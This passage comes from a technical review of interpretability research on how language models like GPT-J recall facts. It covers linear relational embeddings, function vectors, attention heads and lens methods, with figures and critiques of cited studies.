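| Person to instrument | 6 | 59 | 76 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14 | 39 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations, and it was especially high for grammatical ones. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) found a similar pattern in three other models, where word inflections were almost perfectly linear and encyclopedic relations were much less so.

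The LREs also beat simpler linear methods, such as adding a fixed vector to s or fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. The regression was at a disadvantage because it was fitted to only eight pairs of states, while each Jacobian contains over 16 million derivatives. In a more informative comparison, LREs did much worse when they used the subject's token embedding, before any layer had processed it, which fits Geva's account of enrichment.

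The linear methods failed most clearly on company CEOs. GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies (about 90, according to an appendix), but none of the linear methods agreed with it more than 6% of the time. The methods did worst on relations whose objects are people or companies. Hernandez's group suggests that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

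In an interview for MIT News' *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism* (2024), Hernandez said that there are "sometimes really simple mechanisms" inside these models, but also that "not everything is linearly encoded". He took the failures to suggest that the model stores those facts in a more intricate way. But the experiment tests retrieval, and a model could store CEOs in the same way as capitals and retrieve them differently. The article also said that the functions retrieved the right information more than 60% of the time, but this is true of almost half the relations, not all of them.

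Scoring only the first token inflates some results. The dataset's 69 universities have 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, so some of that relation's 64% faithfulness is probably spurious. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) report that a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. They also found the same wide spread across relations in that model (87.5% for capitals, 7.5% for fathers). Shared first tokens do not explain the successes in general, since in 26 of the 47 relations every object has its own first token. They also make the failures look better than they are. The 968 fathers in the dataset share 400 first tokens, and the LRE still matched GPT-J on only 7% of them.

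Across relations, faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84, so the LREs that best predict the model's answers also tend to be the ones that can change them. This correlation is a little inflated because the group chose β to make the two measures agree as well as possible. With β at 1, it was 0.58, though the value they chose, 2.25, was also about the best for faithfulness. They also chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximize causality. When they maximized faithfulness instead, the correlation was still strong, at 0.74.

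For nearly every relation, causality was higher than faithfulness. This may be partly because b cancels out in the edit, so an error in b affects predictions but not edits. An LRE can therefore steer the model even if it doesn't fully describe how the model answers.

### The drop in later layers

LREs work only up to a certain depth. For the sport an athlete plays, faithfulness in GPT-J was high from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a "mode switch", in which later layers erase the subject's attributes to make room for predicting the next word. To test this, they removed the words between subject and object, leaving a list like "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". The word right after the subject was now the sport itself, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

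Geva's account offers a simpler explanation of the same result. If attention has already copied the sport to the end of the prompt by layer 17, changing the subject's state after that has little effect on the output. The Jacobian is then close to zero, and the LRE fails even if the state still contains the sport. In the shortened prompt, the subject's last token is also the last token of the prompt, so its state always feeds into the prediction. The group similarly note that in their causality test, an edit at a late layer may fail because earlier layers have already passed on information about the original subject. The drop is therefore good evidence of when the model reads the subject, but weaker evidence that it erases anything.

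### The attribute lens

An LRE can also show what a hidden state contains when the model is writing about something else. The group's "attribute lens" applies the LRE for a chosen relation to a hidden state and decodes the result into words. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gave basketball and the lens for universities gave Princeton, both correct for the former senator. Hernandez told MIT News that the model encodes all of this even if it writes about other things.

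The main test used 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J output a falsehood. For example, a prompt might state twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of England, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. In a second version, the prompt stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. The lens ranked the true answer first in 63% of cases, compared with 3% for the model's output.

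So a repeated falsehood can control what GPT-J writes while the subject's state still carries the true answer. But the group used only facts that GPT-J gets right without the falsehood. The test therefore doesn't show how often the state carries the right answer when GPT-J makes an ordinary mistake, the kind REMEDI's detector could barely predict.

A lens of this kind also returns an answer when the model has no knowledge of the subject. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models may do something similar. They asked four chat models questions about invented subjects, such as which constellation the made-up star Bolo-03459 is in, where the right response is to decline. Across 15 relations, the models made up answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The study measured linearity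 with a fitted map instead of a Jacobian. One possible reason for the correlation is that a linear readout easily produces a plausible constellation for any input that looks like a star, though the study is correlational and doesn't test this mechanism.

### Frequency in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why LREs work for capitals but not for constellations. They fitted LREs for 24 of the factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data is public, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in that data. In the OLMo models, this count correlated more strongly with causality (0.82) than the subject's frequency (0.66) or the object's (0.59) did.

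Causality was consistently above 90% once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J or 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training this happened, and very common relations already had good LREs at the earliest checkpoint. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named 84% of the constellations correctly, but causality was 44%. Like GPT-J with company CEOs, OLMo-7B could recall facts that an LRE didn't capture, and Merullo's group leave open how it does so.

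Frequency is a better-supported explanation than the number of possible answers, but the two are hard to separate because there are few countries and writers mention them often, while the parents of minor celebrities are numerous and obscure. Merullo's group say they relied on causality because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to almost everything. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are Antarctica.

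### Linear maps that an LRE misses

A low score can also mean that the method missed a linear map that exists. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compared LREs with a linear probe trained on thousands of sentences to reproduce the model's answer probabilities. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four properties of sentences: language, tense, whether the sentence states an opinion, and whether it is true.

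At the middle layer, the probe matched both models' answers on tense and truth with F1 scores above 0.90 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). For language it scored 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma, so linearity depends on the model as well as the relation. The LREs came close to the probe only on truth, and their results depended heavily on β. Language and tense were already linear in early layers, while the more abstract properties were most linear in the middle layers.

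Asking for "Valid" or "Invalid" instead of "True" or "False" changed the results considerably in Gemma, especially in early layers, but made little difference in Llama. Hernandez's group had found their LREs stable under rewording, with faithfulness between 84% and 87% for four versions of the question about capitals.

Valer's results mean that a failed LRE is not enough to conclude that a relation is nonlinear. They don't show that the relation between a company and its CEO is linear, since the tested properties each have between two and twenty possible answers and none is a fact about a named entity. A trained probe may also pick up information that the model doesn't use.

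### Whether linearity is an accident of one model

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, a relation is linear either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. Under those conditions, a linear relation is not a quirk of one network, even though models that make identical predictions can have different internal states.

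The idea is easiest to see in a simple case. Let f(s) be a model's final-layer state after it reads a subject s, and f(s, q) its state after it reads the subject followed by a relation q. The relation is linear if f(s, q) = A f(s) + a for every s. Now take a second model, g, with states of the same size and the same predictions. If both models use all the dimensions of their states, earlier theorems guarantee that f = Mg for some invertible matrix M. Substituting this into the definition gives

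g(s, q) = (M⁻¹AM) g(s) + M⁻¹a

The relation is therefore also linear in g, with a different matrix. Marconato's group extended the result to models of different sizes that don't use every dimension. For these models, the relation must depend only on the parts of the state that affect predictions, because a second model could distort the other parts in any way.

The theorem applies only to models that make exactly equal predictions on every text, which separately trained models never do. It also concerns final-layer states, while LREs start from a middle layer. It therefore makes similar results across models less surprising but doesn't guarantee them. Relations that were linear in GPT-J tended to be linear in GPT-2 XL too (rank correlation 0.85) and, to a lesser extent, in LLaMA-13B (0.71).

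### One function per relation

Hernandez's group computed a separate LRE for each relation. MIT News described the model as using one function for the instrument a person plays and another for the state where a person was born. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues tested how separate these functions are in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), applying the map for each of the 47 relations to the subjects of all the others. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on another one. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic partly worked on one another's subjects.

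Christ's group conclude that the maps pick out broad properties of a subject, such as its associated country, which applies to both dishes and capital cities. This would also explain why they could compress all 47 matrices, which contain 788 million numbers in total, into a shared structure with fewer than a million and get better scores than with Jacobian LREs. They trained their maps on the correct answers, so the maps differ somewhat from the functions that Hernandez's group extracted from the model. Some of the overlap comes from scoring only the first token. For example, the map for a word's first letter did well at turning adjectives into superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

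## Function vectors, and what the subject and the relation each contribute

Hernandez's group chose the relation for each LRE in advance, so the method doesn't explain how a model recognizes that a prompt asks for a country's capital and not its currency. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a few attention heads supply this information. The sum of these heads' outputs is a "function vector", and adding it to an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task.

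Hernandez is not an author of the function vectors paper, but Todd and colleagues thank him for "valuable advice and mentorship", cite both REMEDI and the LRE study, and use five datasets from the LRE study. Two of Todd's co-authors, Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau, had also worked on that study.

### Extracting the vector

When a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and ends with an eleventh country, a model can work out the task from the examples, an ability called in-context learning. Todd's group looked for the attention heads responsible by running GPT-J on 100 such prompts for each task and averaging each head's output at the last token.

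They then shuffled the answers, so that Italy might appear with Tokyo, which left the model with little indication of the task. In these shuffled prompts they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. A head's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

effect = P(right answer, one head replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

This works much like causal tracing, but it corrupts the examples instead of the subject. The average comes from prompts about many different countries, so it can carry information about the task but not about which city to name.

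The group measured this effect for each of GPT-J's 448 heads, averaged it over 18 tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest effects. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs. All tasks use the same ten heads, which lie mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

To test the vectors, the group added them about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of prompts with a single word and no examples. They used six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals. Average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only words that the model gets right when given ten examples. Adding the average hidden state of the whole layer instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters a lot.

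The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the vector for capitals, it continued with "you think of Amsterdam".

### The loss of effect in late layers

Function vectors work when added in early or middle layers but have almost no effect in late ones. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a vector added at layer 9 is still part of the sum at the end. If the vector worked by directly raising the scores of certain words, adding it at the last layer should work equally well. It doesn't, so the later layers must process the vector in some way, and Todd's group conclude that it triggers a nonlinear computation.

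The drop shows only that later layers transform the vector, and a linear transformation could cause the same drop. The group's argument from antonyms is stronger. If adding a fixed vector v to "big" gave "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big" again, so 2v = 0 and v would be zero. Yet the antonym vector works about half the time in GPT-J. This rules out a fixed offset between word vectors, but not a linear transformation, since a matrix can swap two vectors.

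The group also checked whether a function vector only promotes a list of likely answers. When they passed the vector for capitals through GPT-J's output layer, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They built a substitute that promotes the same top 100 words, and it reached 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the real vector. On four of the other five tasks, such substitutes stayed below 6%. Promoting city names may explain much of the effect for capitals, but the vectors for those four tasks must do more than promote likely answers.

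### Country to capital, seen both ways

GPT-J's function vector for capitals produces the right answer 83.2% of the time, and its LRE for the same relation has a faithfulness of 88%, but these scores measure different things. The function vector is added at the last token and is the same for Japan as for Peru. It specifies only the task, so the rest of the network still has to compute the answer, Tokyo. The LRE starts from the hidden state for Japan and replaces the rest of the network with a formula that gives Tokyo directly.

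One finding points to a nonlinear computation and the other to a linear one, but they don't conflict, because an LRE holds the relation fixed. Multiplication works the same way. The product xy is linear in x for any fixed y, but it isn't linear in x and y together, since doubling both quadruples the result. A model could similarly compute

o ≈ W_r s + b_r

with a different matrix W_r and offset b_r for each relation r. For any one relation this is linear in the subject's state s, while switching between relations is a nonlinear step that a function vector could control.

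A good LRE doesn't guarantee a good function vector. GPT-J's LRE for an athlete's sport works well in the middle layers, but Todd's group found that the function vector for the same task had little effect.

Function vectors can also be combined, to some extent. To get GPT-J to name the capital of the last country in a list, the group took the vector for "capital of the first item", added the vector for "copy the last item" and subtracted the vector for "copy the first item". GPT-J got 60% right with the combined vector, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. So for capitals, the model partly separates which item to use from what to do with it. The same arithmetic failed for French translation, where accuracy was 6%.

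### Later tests of the heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads impaired in-context learning more than removing induction heads did, although many researchers had thought induction heads were mainly responsible for it. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

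Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate function vector from each example in a prompt and found that a weighted sum of these closely matched the vector for the whole prompt. When some examples fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones.

A function vector seems to specify what to output in a particular prompt format, not only the abstract relation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, an antonym vector from English prompts promoted "sweet" as the opposite of "salty", while the vector from French prompts promoted French words and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket. A different set of attention heads encoded the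 concept more consistently across formats, but had a weaker effect on the model's answers.

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some heads that respond to the task in small Pythia models support the right answer, while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The tasks were made up and had two possible answers, and the models were not good at them (one model's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%), so the result may not carry over to factual recall in larger models.

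### Predicting linearity from the subject

If the relation comes from a few heads near the end of the prompt, the subject's state has to supply the rest. Rohweder and colleagues proposed that this explains why LREs work for some relations and not others. LREs in OLMo-3-7B had worked far better for capitals than for fathers. They suspected that a country's hidden state already makes its capital prominent, whereas a person's does little to suggest their father's name.

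To test this they built an "entity lens", which estimates what a model is ready to output about a subject before any question has come up. They put eight reference entities of the same type, such as other countries, into the prompt "{} is known for". As for an LRE, they computed the Jacobian for each one. The main version of the lens is

lens(s) = average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the state of reference entity i and Jᵢ its Jacobian. Decoding the result gives a ranked list of words. The group then looked up how high the model's own answer to a relation ranked in this list. Capitals typically ranked around 7th and fathers around 5,000th.

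Across the 28 relations in the LRE dataset whose subjects are named entities, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the group left out any one type of subject, and rose slightly when they controlled for the number of subjects per answer and for how common the answers were. The number of training documents that mention both subject and object, a measure close to the one Merullo's group favoured, had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness in the same model.

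Rohweder's group slightly overstate their case when they conclude that linearity depends largely on what the subject's state already carries, and not on the relation. Computing the lens takes no information about the relation, but scoring it requires the model's answer to the relation's prompt. For the same athletes, an LRE works for their sport and another fails for their father, so linearity can't be a property of the subject alone. It seems to depend on how prominent the attribute is in the subject's state. In a check that supports this, the group let the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often it mentioned the right object. It named a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time, and across 14 relations these rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the lens's success.

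The result is less robust outside OLMo. In GPT-J, the model Hernandez's group used for most of their work, the correlation was 0.43, and simply decoding the subject's state through the output layer did slightly better (0.47). This simpler method also did better in Qwen3 8B (0.79 against 0.66). The correlation also depends on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B the original prompt gave only 0.34, and the group reached 0.66 by starting it with a blank line, a change they also made for GPT-J and two other models. They did this because the first position in a prompt can have abnormally large hidden states, but a measure of what a subject's state contains should ideally not depend on a blank line.

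The lens is also a poor guide when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. An LRE can correctly pick a landmark's continent even if the landmark doesn't evoke that continent, because there are few continents to choose from. The main result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that LREs work by using the information the lens detects.

### Problems with the dataset

Within a single relation, the lens was much worse at predicting which facts the LRE would get right. The median correlation was 0.24, and for the relation linking people to the universities they attended it was −0.40. Rohweder's group blame this partly on the dataset that Hernandez and his colleagues compiled.

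The model may associate a name with the wrong entity. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the lens's top word was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", as if Cnc meant computer-controlled machine tools.

The other problem is first-token scoring. In six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share their first token with another object. For mothers, 61% do. The group recommend scoring complete answers and checking which entity a model associates with each name. The criticisms are sensible, but the group did not rerun the study on a corrected dataset, so the weak predictions for individual facts may also have other causes.

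### Exchanging the parts of an LRE

Rohweder's group also split the LRE formula, βWs + b, into a subject term, βWs, and an offset, b, which is the same for every subject. If the offset carries the relation, an LRE for capitals should still give capitals when its subject term comes from a different relation.

They tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil, so that no answer could be right for both relations. They combined the offset for "capital" with the subject term for "largest city", and vice versa. They did the same with the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right.

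| Offset from | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens as subject term | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The offset for capitals produced 12 capitals when combined with the subject term for largest cities, as many as with its own subject term. The offset alone produced none, so both parts are necessary. The version of the entity lens used here, which doesn't subtract the reference states, replaced the subject term well for athletes but only moderately for countries.

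For these pairs, the model behaves roughly as if one matrix W served both relations and only the offset changed. This fits the finding by Christ's group that maps for different relations overlap. But the paired relations are very similar, and a subject term from a prompt about currencies produced only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, so the matrix must depend on the relation to some extent. The LREs themselves got only 12 of the 22 countries right, although the model itself answered correctly for all of them. The group also chose β after looking at earlier results for some of the same subjects. Fathers and mothers would have made a better test, but their LREs almost never give the right name.

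Like a function vector, the offset specifies the relation and is the same for every subject. They can't be the same vector, because the offset belongs to the final layer, where function vectors have almost no effect. The layers in between might convert one into the other, but neither study tests this.

### One subject state for many relations

Rohweder's group adapted their lens from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). An LRE averages Jacobians over examples of one relation, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them over 1,000 varied texts and all later positions in each text. For every word in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens gives a direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to output that word at some point.

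Gurnee's group used these directions to swap one subject for another. When they replaced the direction for France with the one for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model gave the right answer for China each time. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Countries worked best. So a single change to the subject can alter the answers to several questions, as one would expect if the relation comes from elsewhere. However, the group also lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without these directions, so ordinary recall may not depend on them, even though later layers can evidently use them.

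*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how subject and relation could combine. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store all the facts for N subjects and R relations if each subject's vector consists of R blocks, one for each answer. Japan's vector would have a block for Tokyo, one for Japanese and one for the yen. A small MLP then uses the relation to select the right block. The vectors need only about 6R log N dimensions, so they grow slowly as subjects are added. The design needs a similar total number of parameters to others, but it stores most of the facts in the subjects' vectors instead of the MLP.

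In this model, extracting a given block is linear in the subject's vector, but using the relation to select the block is not. The model is therefore a concrete example where LREs and function vectors would both work.

The group trained small transformers on random facts and found this structure. They then froze a trained network, made up new facts, and gave each subject a new vector that encoded its facts. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so its MLP had learned to select attributes and had not just memorized particular answers. When the vectors were too small to hold everything, about 80% of the wrong answers were other attributes of the right subject.

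For pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel's group trained linear probes on five models to predict an object from the subject's hidden state. The probes did better in the middle and later layers than at the input, as Geva's account of enrichment would predict. Rohweder's group point out that this is also compatible with the older account of storage. Early and middle layers could look up a subject's attributes in their weights, as Meng's group proposed, and the relation could then select among those attributes.
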